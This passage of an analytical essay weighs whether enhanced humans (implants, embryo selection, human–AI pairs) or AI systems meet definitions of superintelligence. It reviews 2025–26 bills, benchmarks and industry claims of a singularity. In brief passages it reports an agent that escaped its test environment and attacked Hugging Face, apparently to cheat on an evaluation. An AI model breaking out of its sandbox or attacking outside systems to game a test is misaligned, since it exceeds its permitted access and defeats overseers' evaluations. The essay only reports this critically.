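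Implants for writing and speech show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a trial in which two participants tried to move their paralysed fingers while an AI model predicted which keys they meant. The faster one typed 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. An earlier implant in a speech-related brain region reached 78 words a minute, but its median error rate was 25%. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, who used a speech implant to produce 1.9 million words in almost two years. He averaged about 56 words a minute, which is slower than natural speech.

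These results are hard to compare. English text carries only about one bit per letter, because readers can guess many letters from context. On that estimate, 22 words a minute is about 2 bits per second and 56 words a minute about 5, so a cursor can have a higher score than a speech implant that is far better for conversation. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jones, 2026) shows that the usual scores can also overstate performance, because they cover only the words that a system supports. A device that supports only 50 words can get a perfect score and still be of little help to someone who needs other words.

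*Think Fast*, by the implant company Paradromics, reports the highest figure, more than 200 bits per second, from tests on sheep. Researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep and measured how well the implant could identify them from activity in the part of the brain that handles hearing. The result shows how much the electrodes can pick up, but the sheep weren't trying to communicate anything. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first human participant had used the device to speak in real time, including on a phone call with her grandchildren.

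The main limit may be the brain rather than the electrodes. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. The measure counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task, so for typing it includes which key someone presses but not how hard. Meister told *Scientific American* that if Elon Musk connected his brain to a computer, Musk could communicate with it no faster than by telephone.

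*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts speech at about 40 bits per second and other behaviour below 50. He runs Paradromics and so has an interest in the higher figure, but even 50 bits per second is far slower than the rate at which computers exchange data.

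*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why better electrodes might not help much beyond a certain point. A device may detect a word a person is about to say, but also words she has considered and rejected. She still has to choose which ones to express, and extra electrodes don't make her choose faster. Jiang admits that all the estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so nobody has measured whether there is a faster inner stream of plans.

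If the limit is real, bandwidth doesn't distinguish Ana from Carla, because an implant would exchange deliberate thoughts with a computer about as slowly as a voice or a keyboard does. The limit also doesn't rule out superhuman ability in either of them, because a slow link can still help a lot. A mathematician could state a conjecture in 500 letters, which would take 50 seconds at 10 bits per second, and a machine could answer "false" in a single bit. That answer might save her ten years.

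These implants were not meant to make their users cleverer, and none of them does. Like iodised salt, they satisfy the hardware condition but fail the smartest-human test.

### Choosing between embryos

Ben would have no trouble with bandwidth, but embryo selection can't yet produce anyone like him. In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and implant one. A laboratory can read the DNA of each and calculate a score that predicts some trait, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, simulated ten million couples and estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would give an average gain of 11.5 IQ points over choosing at random.

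The estimate assumes that the predicted scores of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If the genetic score captures half of that variance, and the variance among siblings is half that of the population, the embryos' scores have a variance of about 56 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points. The best of a hundred would gain about 19 points and the best of a thousand about 24, so each additional embryo soon adds very little.

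Real polygenic scores capture less than half of the variance. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumes a score that captures about a third, using the methods of 2016 and 2017, and estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would add at most 9 IQ points. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a gain of 6 points, which would correspond to a score that captures about 14%. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

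Companies already sell selection for traits of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains why the companies' scores need testing within families. A score can seem to predict a trait because it identifies people from favourable backgrounds, but embryos from the same couple would share that background. Parents therefore need to know how well the score predicts differences between siblings.

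Even by the 2014 estimate, Ben would fall far short of the level he needs. If his parents were average, a gain of 11.5 points would give him an expected IQ of 111.5, and more than a fifth of people score higher. The best of a thousand embryos would have an expected IQ of about 124, which roughly one person in twenty exceeds. Brilliant parents could have children who score higher still, but one round of selection among their embryos would mostly produce children like those that exceptional families sometimes have without it. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of selection alone over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

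EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a procedure for repeated selection, in which scientists would select an embryo, grow eggs and sperm from its stem cells, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. No child would have to be born in between, so many generations of selection could fit into a few years. Scientists can't yet do this in humans, mainly because deriving eggs and sperm from stem cells is difficult.

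If every round added 11.5 points, five rounds would add 57.5, a level that about one person in 16,000 reaches naturally. Ten rounds would add 115, a level that roughly one person in 10^14 would reach on a normal distribution, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. So this procedure could in principle produce someone smarter than anyone in history. But each round uses up some of the genetic variation, so later gains would shrink. Nobody knows, either, whether scores based on ordinary people would still work so far outside the normal range.

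### What a person adds to a machine

Carla's enhancement is the only one of the three that many people already use. To judge whether she is part of the achievement, one can compare how well she and the assistant perform together with how well each performs alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 performance measurements from 106 experiments that made this comparison, all published between January 2020 and June 2023.

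People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Malone told MIT Sloan that "many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better".

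The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One experiment used the same design for different tasks and produced both outcomes.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
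| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. People who were bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, overruled the machine at the wrong times.

The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and the participants were doctors, students and online workers, not the world's most capable people. About 85% of the measurements concerned choices between fixed options. On open-ended tasks, combining people with AI showed a small gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, which would matter most for a claim of greater-than-human intelligence.

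A later trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published in October 2024, had a similar result. Fifty doctors worked through difficult diagnoses, and half of the doctors had GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others. The model alone scored far higher than either group, but the doctors who had it made little use of its better answers.

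Chess had gone through both stages earlier. In 1998 Kasparov organised a match in which he and Veselin Topalov each used a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than skill at chess. Programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules them is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one.

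The two amateurs are a good test case for whether a tool enhances its user. With their computers, they played better than any human, but any grandmaster would have beaten them easily without the computers. It seems more natural to call the team superhuman at chess than to call the amateurs superhuman, and the same goes for Carla. She and her assistant resemble a two-member company, and they count as a greater-than-human intelligence only if such a group can.

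Carla's advantage may also be temporary. While the assistant is weaker than the best people, Carla and the assistant may get results together that neither could get alone, and the pair might surpass everyone before the assistant does. Once the assistant outdoes all humans by itself, it meets the definition, and her corrections may make its results worse.

### The arguments for counting enhanced people

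The definitions of Vinge, Bostrom and the Singularity Institute concern what an intellect can do, not what it is made of. Bostrom's 1998 definition allows brain tissue grown in a dish, so it would be odd to exclude similar tissue only because it was in Ben's head.

Enhanced humans are even harder to exclude when the change is gradual. Suppose surgeons replaced Ana's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that worked slightly better. By the end, most people would consider her a machine, and if she were smarter than everyone else, she would count under most definitions. Someone who counted only machines would have to say how much of her brain had to be artificial before she counted. If she was already smarter than everyone else when half of it was artificial, nothing about intelligence would explain why she didn't count until later.

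The consequences for everyone else could also be much the same whether the crucial design came from Ben or from a computer. Good's argument requires a designer better than the people who built it, and a sufficiently enhanced person would be a better designer of machines than anyone before her. If she built a machine that surpassed her, the intelligence explosion would have begun with a human being.

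### The arguments against

Hutter thinks physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity through drugs or genetic engineering. With brain–computer interfaces, he expects only the artificial part to grow without limit, until the biological brain is superfluous and the extended person is effectively software.

However, Hutter uses "singularity" to mean an infinite change in a finite time. A limit on brain intelligence would prevent that, but the smartest-human test requires only that the limit be higher than the smartest person so far. His point about implants is a stronger objection, because it suggests that enhanced people like Ana would be a stage on the way to machines, and that this stage might be short.

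Human generations are also long. Selection that added 6 IQ points per 25-year generation would raise IQ more slowly than the Flynn effect, which added 7.5 points over a similar period. Even if scientists could complete ten rounds of selection in the laboratory, the resulting child would need some 20 years to grow up and several more to learn a field. By contrast, developers can train and replace an AI model within months.

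The largest difference between an enhanced person and an AI may be that the AI can be copied. Once an AI surpasses everyone, its owners can run a thousand copies as soon as they have the computers. Even a clone of an enhanced person would have to grow up first, and would not know what the original knew. An enhanced person might therefore change history no more than Newton did, while copies of a successful program could do the work of many people.

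These are strong reasons to expect machines to have larger effects, but they don't affect whether Ben is smarter than any human. They would exclude him only if the definition required an intelligence explosion.

The definition needs only a threshold in ability, which answers the further objection that enhancement has no sharp threshold. Someone might gain six points from selection, another five from a better childhood and a few from a drug, and there would be no particular day on which she stopped being an ordinary human. The test is whether she surpasses the best people, and how she got there is a separate question. AI also improves in small steps, and nobody treats that as proof that a machine can never pass the human level.

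### The moving yardstick

If enhanced people count as humans, enhancing them can raise the level that a machine must exceed to be superhuman. Suppose that general ability could be scored, and that the best unenhanced person scores 100, Ana scores 130 after enhancement surgery, and a new AI scores 120. The AI is more capable than any unenhanced person but less capable than Ana, so it is not superhuman if she counts as human. It would have been superhuman if Ana had decided against surgery, even though her decision has nothing to do with the AI.

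Counting Ben as human changes the test little, because selected children will remain within the natural range for the foreseeable future. Counting Carla changes it much more. If a person with an AI assistant counts as a human, each new model that people can use raises the standard it has to beat, so no such model will ever surpass the best human. Anyone can ask the AI a question and pass on its answer, so the best person with the AI can always do at least as well as the AI alone. In the experiments, people often did worse than the AI, but only because they overruled it. A person who always deferred to it would at least match it, apart from the time needed to relay its answers.

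Setting the human standard at a fixed date avoids this, as Bostrom did with "current" minds and Vinge with "present-day humans". But a date alone no longer settles which tools those people may use. "Present-day humans" in 2005 had search engines and spreadsheets, while in 2026 they have AI systems that write programs and proofs. The comparison should therefore be with people who have unaltered brains and use tools that don't do the thinking under test. A mathematician could have paper and a library, but not a program that finds proofs. A definition therefore has to separate hardware from tools for the humans in the comparison too, even if the only candidate is a machine.

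### Enhancing people first

Some people want enhanced humans to arrive before superintelligent machines, so that those humans can help make the machines safe. MIRI already described repeated embryo selection as strategically relevant to "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI that reliably acts in people's interests, in *New Paper* (2013), a blog post about Shulman and Bostrom's article.

Yudkowsky has since reversed the order of his early plans, in which AI came first and enhancement was a fallback. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international halt to superintelligence development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the problems involved are too hard to solve now, but suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might be able to solve them later. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to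 promote genetic methods of enhancement, partly for the same reason.

Neuralink has a different aim, which Jiang describes as increasing the bandwidth between humans and machines to achieve symbiosis with AI. This would enhance people alongside the machines rather than ahead of them. Paradromics also says it wants to "restore and enhance human capabilities", but its 2026 trial concerns only restoring them.

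The evidence on implants and selection suggests that enhancing people first would require a very long halt. A child selected in 2027 would not be an experienced researcher until around 2055, and one round of selection would make her only slightly more likely to be an outstanding one. Repeated selection might have a much larger effect, but the method would first have to work and regulators would have to accept it. Implants could help sooner because adults can have them, but nobody has yet shown that one makes a healthy person more intelligent.

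Enhanced researchers might be useful without passing the smartest-human test. A hundred people as able as the best alive today could speed up research on AI safety, and each would be within the human range. If the plan succeeded fully and produced people beyond that range, it would cause a singularity under the Singularity Institute's definition before any machine did.

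## The test applied to AI systems in 2025 and 2026

No enhanced person has come close to passing the smartest-human test, so in practice people apply it to AI. By 2025, forecasting questions, petitions and draft laws used the term "superintelligence" and needed a definition of what machines must outperform.

### A forecasting question, a petition and two bills

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the user casens (2021) asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how long the first superintelligent AI would take to follow a weaker kind of general AI. To count, an AI must be able to do any task that people could do in 2021, as well as or better than the best humans in each domain. Matching the best humans is enough, whereas Good's machine had to far surpass everyone. The year fixes the tasks and seems meant to fix the people too, since one example is a discovery worthy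 of a 2021 Nobel Prize, but the criteria don't strictly rule out comparing the AI with the best people of a later year.

The tasks include professional football, cooking and psychotherapy, so they go well beyond Good's "intellectual activities". An AI may pass by designing robots, one to beat footballers and another to operate on brains, even if neither robot can do the other's job. It has up to a week to learn or invent whatever it needs. The candidate is therefore the AI together with everything it can build in that time, which is more like a company than a single mind. A human company that did equally well would not count, because the question covers only AI.

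In late 2025 the forecasters' combined estimate was 32.6 months. A separate group of forecasters gave 22.4 months for a superintelligent "oracle", which usually means an AI that only answers questions. If the two groups reasoned similarly, removing football and cooking from the test would bring the estimated arrival of superintelligence forward by about 10 months.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of AI, released it on 22 October. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It doesn't specify whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together.

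The sentence that demands the prohibition doesn't mention AI, so taken alone it would also forbid producing a sufficiently enhanced child. But the accompanying text refers to AI companies, and a signatory who explained the statement in Asia Times was plainly thinking of AI systems. Whether the prohibition covers only AI matters to people who want to halt AI so that enhanced humans can work on safety first, because a broader prohibition would forbid creating those humans too.

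The two American bills set lower standards. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, define artificial superintelligence by three features, and an AI must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- it can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments;
- it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across most domains or tasks;
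- it may be able to alter itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The second feature doesn't specify which humans. If it means average ones, the feature is close to what most people call human-level AI. The third feature concerns danger, and it would exclude a machine that outthought everyone but could not change itself. The bill covers only machines. An implant might count as a device that runs AI, but the person who has it would not. The bill's definition of AI refers to "human-defined objectives", so a machine that chose its own goals might not count as AI.

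These flaws would do little harm, because developers' duties depend on the amount of computation used in training. Anyone who trains a system with more than 10^26 operations must take part in a government testing programme, however capable the system is. The definition of superintelligence only guides what the programme looks for and reports to Congress.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill in which the definition of superintelligence decides what is illegal. The definition covers an AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Current language models arguably match an ordinary person at a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could claim that existing chatbots are superintelligent. The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the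 disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how its intelligence compares with a human's. This resembles the reading-group defence of Bostrom, which held that power was what really mattered.

### What the AI companies mean by the word

The strictest recent standard comes from Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, so that the experts cannot build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. The machine must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

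With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work, which the machine must surpass within a year. The human side may rely on its best individual or on a group of whatever size works best, so a poorly organized group doesn't lower the threshold. The machine may consist of millions of copies. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold this high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, which had caused Bostrom much difficulty.

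Genewein and colleagues also considered a different test, in which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues had compared an AI alone with the same AI working with a person, and this test extends that comparison to all tasks at once. Genewein and colleagues thought it might be much harder to pass, because people who work with an AI may still improve its results long after it has surpassed them.

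In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. A laureate in one field may be weak in another, but he presumably means someone of that standard in each field, since he expects the AI to write extremely good novels. This is still a lower bar than the smartest-human test, because a typical laureate is not the best person in the field.

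Writing for Microsoft in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says that superintelligence goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defines it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*.

| Wording | Human standard | Range of tasks | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question | Best humans in each domain | Any task people could do in 2021 | Equal or better |
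| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | "Human" performance | Most domains or tasks | Equal or better |
| Sanders and Casar | "Human" performance | A broad range | Equal or better |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |
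| Amodei | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Smarter |

These definitions all apply the test to machines, which excludes enhanced humans. The standard ranges from an unspecified human to an entire research field. Definitions from the 1990s differed on the standard too, but they left open what kind of candidate could meet it.

### Altman's and Musk's claims

The claim that the singularity has already begun comes mostly from people who run AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made one of the earliest recent versions of it in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025. He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In the next sentence he said that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, which means it had not yet done so. The singularity was therefore still to come by the definition of Vinge or the Singularity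 Institute.

Altman also said that, in some big sense, ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". His reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day, so a small improvement or fault could have enormous effects. The same is true of the electricity grid. Altman's claim was about ChatGPT's reach, not about whether it thought better than anyone.

He wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve", and that the singularity happens bit by bit. An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it. On this account, which is close to Lorrey's horizon, no date is special, and someone could have announced the singularity just as reasonably fifty years ago.

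By July 2026 Altman had dropped the qualifications. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the *Relentless* podcast, adding, "This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the remark with an incident a few days earlier, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on an evaluation.

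Elon Musk had already said on another podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He described the singularity as a point of no return at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Later that month, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI "smarter than any human" might exist by the end of the year and would exist no later than 2027, as The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) reports. The two statements are consistent only if the singularity can begin before anything has surpassed the smartest human. He may be using the word for the process leading up to that event.

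At the end of January he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "just the very early stages of the singularity". As evidence, he said that humanity used less than a billionth of the Sun's power (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Energy use would be relevant to some of the accounts of acceleration that Eden listed, but not to whether a mind is greater than human. In the summer he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things", and in November he credited a mathematical result to "super intelligence".

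Electrek (2026) points out that in 2024 Musk predicted human-level general AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when that didn't happen. His record is a reason to give his forecasts little weight, but it is less relevant to his claims about the present, which anyone can check if they know what he means by "singularity".

Other industry leaders have been more careful. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, as saying we are in the "foothills of the singularity", and notes that Amodei prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". Axios defines the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. The claim has some merit by that definition, because AI helps to build AI, though people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers.

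### The replies

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied to Altman on 31 July in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They start by defining the singularity as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, so fast that people can't predict or control what follows. They attribute this definition to Vinge's 1993 paper and call it precise.

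Vinge's definition was broader than Riemer and Peter's, which leaves out his routes to superhuman intelligence through networks, interfaces and biology. They also make self-improvement part of the definition, whereas Vinge expected it as a consequence. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* does mention that Vinge also imagined biological or electronic enhancements to the brain.

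The omission changes what is needed to refute Altman. Showing that OpenAI's models fall short is enough if only machines count, but if Vinge's other routes count too, a refutation must also show that no implant, genetic change or network has produced a greater-than-human mind. None seems to have done so, so the conclusion still holds.

The first of Riemer and Peter's two main arguments is that a language model can't make itself smarter. Training fixes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had the same parameters afterwards. A better model requires a new training run, which people set up. This is true of the models they describe, but Good only required a machine to design a better one, not to change itself. A model with fixed parameters could do that, just as an engineer can design a computer without rewiring her own brain. The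 important part of their argument is that people still start and direct each round of improvement.

Their second argument is that the word "surpass" makes no sense here, because human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs and there is no single scale for ranking people and machines. AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do". Good's definition avoids this objection, as it did Kelly's, because a machine fails his test if a child can do something it can't. Riemer and Peter say it is meaningless to ask whether people or machines are more intelligent, but their own observation implies that, by Good's definition, neither is.

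Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said a singularity would instead involve AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The Hugging Face agent was pursuing a task people had given it until OpenAI shut it down. Such independence would matter a great deal for safety, but most of the definitions since 1965 would count a machine that surpassed everyone at everything, even if it worked only on the problems it was given.

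Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, is the only one of these critics to apply the smartest-human test directly. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he quotes Good's definition and then considers ten tasks, taken from a bet he had made 18 months before, that an AI "as good or better than the best human" should be able to do. By his count, AI could do no more than two. He chose the tasks with his opponent in the bet and judged the results himself, so the exact count matters less than the method. Even three failures would be enough to fail a test that requires superiority at everything.

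He also tests AI against Kurzweil's merger, the loss of human control and the inability to see into the future, and thinks it meets none of these criteria. His complaint that neither Altman nor Musk has defined the term seems justified. Altman's blog post never defines it, and Musk gives no way to tell whether we have passed his point of no return.

### Contests against the best people

Each result below compares an AI with people of a different level of ability. OpenAI says in *AI progress and recommendations* that its systems can "outperform the smartest humans" at some very demanding intellectual competitions but are uneven and have serious weaknesses.

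In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one such competition, teams of three students share a computer and have five hours to solve 12 problems. At the world finals in September 2025, the best human team solved 11. OpenAI announced that its system had solved all 12 under the same time limit, and Google's system solved 10. Beating a team is harder than beating its members individually, so on these problems OpenAI's system exceeded what the individual version of the test requires. But the contestants were students, and some professional programmers are probably better.

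*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraising canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This result bears on the social skills in Bostrom's 1998 definition, but persuasion is only one of them, and someone who excels at it may still be bad at others, such as calming a frightened child or knowing when to say nothing.

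FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Few if any mathematicians could solve so many problems from such different specialities, so the model's overall score is probably higher than the best single person's would be.

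A model can at best tie with the best person on each problem, because whoever wrote the question already knew the answer. A perfect score would show that the model had equalled the question writers. The same limit applies to Vinge's example of a PhD with a workstation taking a written intelligence test.

ARC-AGI-3 raises the question of whether an AI system should be tested with tools. It consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim by playing. People can solve every game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare all models, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the information the model works from.

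GPT-6 Astra has practically caught up with people on this test if the extra software counts as part of the system, but the model on its own is well behind. The software is like Otto's notebook, so anyone who counts the notebook as part of Otto's mind should accept the higher score. But the foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, because it doesn't depend on what each company has added. Neither score can put the model ahead of people, since people already solve every task on the test.

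### New mathematics and the Riemann claim

Unsolved problems have no answer key, so they avoid the ceiling. Altman predicted in 2025 that the next year would probably bring systems with novel insights, and this forecast has held up. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that AI produced or claimed, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow with an external force, a proof of a conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formally checked by software. The list also includes the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in less than two weeks.

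Solving an open problem doesn't make the solver superhuman, even though no person had managed it before. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after more than 350 years of failed attempts, and people regarded him as a very good mathematician. Hundreds of results across many fields from one system are better evidence of superhuman ability, because no mathematician has that range. It is harder to find out how many of those problems the best people had seriously tried to solve, and a neglected problem may be unsolved only because nobody cared about it.

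Mathematicians have tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 21 November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have found a proof with Claude's help, and Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported two days later that other mathematicians were still examining it. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) describes the problem as solved. Outlook India describes it as unsolved and credits Claude with improving a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, a result that two mathematicians examined and that has a formally verifiable proof. The improved bound is safer to rely on until specialists agree on the larger claim.

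Even if the proof is correct, it is unclear who passed the test, because the mathematician and Claude worked as a pair, like Carla and her assistant. The achievement belongs to Claude if it would have found the proof with a mediocre mathematician or with nobody, but to the pair if Claude needed an expert who knew which of its ideas to pursue.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, called the hypothesis possibly the most intellectually demanding problem ever devised. He concluded that the remaining gaps before AI surpasses people in every field "are no longer intelligence". He thinks AI still lacks specialised know-how, technical infrastructure and experiments, but will probably go on to vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field.

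Wang separates aptitude from performance. Bostrom's 2014 definition is about performance, and by Wang's own description today's AI would fail it. Wang's argument also assumes that one difficult achievement reveals a general ability. People make roughly the same inference about each other, since a person who can prove deep theorems can usually learn to do accounts. The inference is much less reliable for machines, which have often done something very hard while failing at something easy.

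Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists the Riemann claim with other events of the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation, five hours apart. A Stanford physicist published a proposal on quantum gravity after months of work with GPT-6 Astra. A historian used the same model to identify, in 22 minutes, the probable artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Bauschard admits that several of the claims need caution. The list is impressive evidence of speed and would suit a definition based on acceleration. The smartest-human test requires each item to hold up on its own, and at least two of them involved a human expert using the model.

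### Whether AI can outdo its own designers

The task that matters most to Good's argument is designing better AI. The evidence comes mainly from companies measuring their own products.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that, on tasks of four to eight hours, even among the agents' successful attempts, more than half had needed a human to step in. A researcher who needed help that often would still be useful, but would not be considered better than the best researchers in the field.

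In the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. The share also doesn't measure how well Claude does the work compared with people. A firm might give a machine a quarter of its work because the machine does it exceptionally well, or because it is cheap and good enough. Even a share of 100% wouldn't show that the research was better than what the company's best people would have done.

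Later reports suggest that the trend has continued. According to therandomarchivist's blog post *2027*, OpenAI gave its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. The company's 2025 safety framework described that level as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Using a fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting. But a mid-career engineer is far less capable than the smartest human, and the framework's comparison is to assisting researchers rather than replacing them.

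Forecasters who take fast progress seriously still place superintelligent AI in the future. Zvi writes in *AI #195*, a weekly survey of AI news, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that "we also might not" see them. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) cites experts who think superintelligent AI may come as soon as 2027. If they are right, Altman was at least several months early.

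### Which versions of the test AI has passed

By late November 2026, the results depended on the version.

| What the AI must do | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match an ordinary person at a broad range of tasks | Passed | Language models write, program and explain better than most people |
| Beat the best people at some demanding tasks | Passed | Programming contests and persuasion |
| Beat the best single person on an overall score | Cannot be judged | The answer depends on how much each ability counts |
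| Equal or beat the best person in every field | Failed | Clear weaknesses remain |
| Beat large groups of experts at virtually everything | Failed | The same weaknesses count against it |
| Design better AI than its makers | Not shown | People still direct the work and often rescue it |

The students and debaters in the second row were among the best available for the experiment, but not necessarily the best alive. Even so, programs surpassed the best humans at narrow tasks such as chess and Go years ago.

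The third row is like the worked example of the mathematician, the negotiator and the engineer, in which the winner changed with the weights, and nobody has a principled way of choosing those weights. GPT-6 Astra may well have passed the smartest person already if mathematics and programming count for most of intelligence, but it probably hasn't if long projects, practical judgment and learning from experience count for as much.

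Failures are easier to show, since one clear gap is enough to fail Good's "all". Failing Bostrom's "practically every field" takes more gaps. The International AI Safety Report for 2026, as Outlook India summarises it, found that general-purpose systems still made basic errors in projects with many steps, and such projects occur in nearly every field. The weakness therefore has more to do with reliability over long work than with ignorance of particular subjects. It could also disappear quickly, and in many fields at once.

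An AI system that fails to match the best individual also fails to match the groups in Genewein and colleagues' definition, because a group can give the problem to that individual. Genewein and colleagues judged current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The lower standards in the two bills are harder to apply. Current models arguably satisfy Sanders and Casar's "broad range", while Hawley and Blumenthal's definition also requires autonomy over long periods and the potential to escape control by self-modification. The Hugging Face attack showed some of this autonomy, but Riemer and Peter pointed out that the model itself had not changed.

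There is no evidence either way for some of the qualities in the older definitions. Bostrom's 1998 definition required a superintelligence to be wiser than the best human brains, but no contest in 2025 or 2026 tested an AI against the wisest people.
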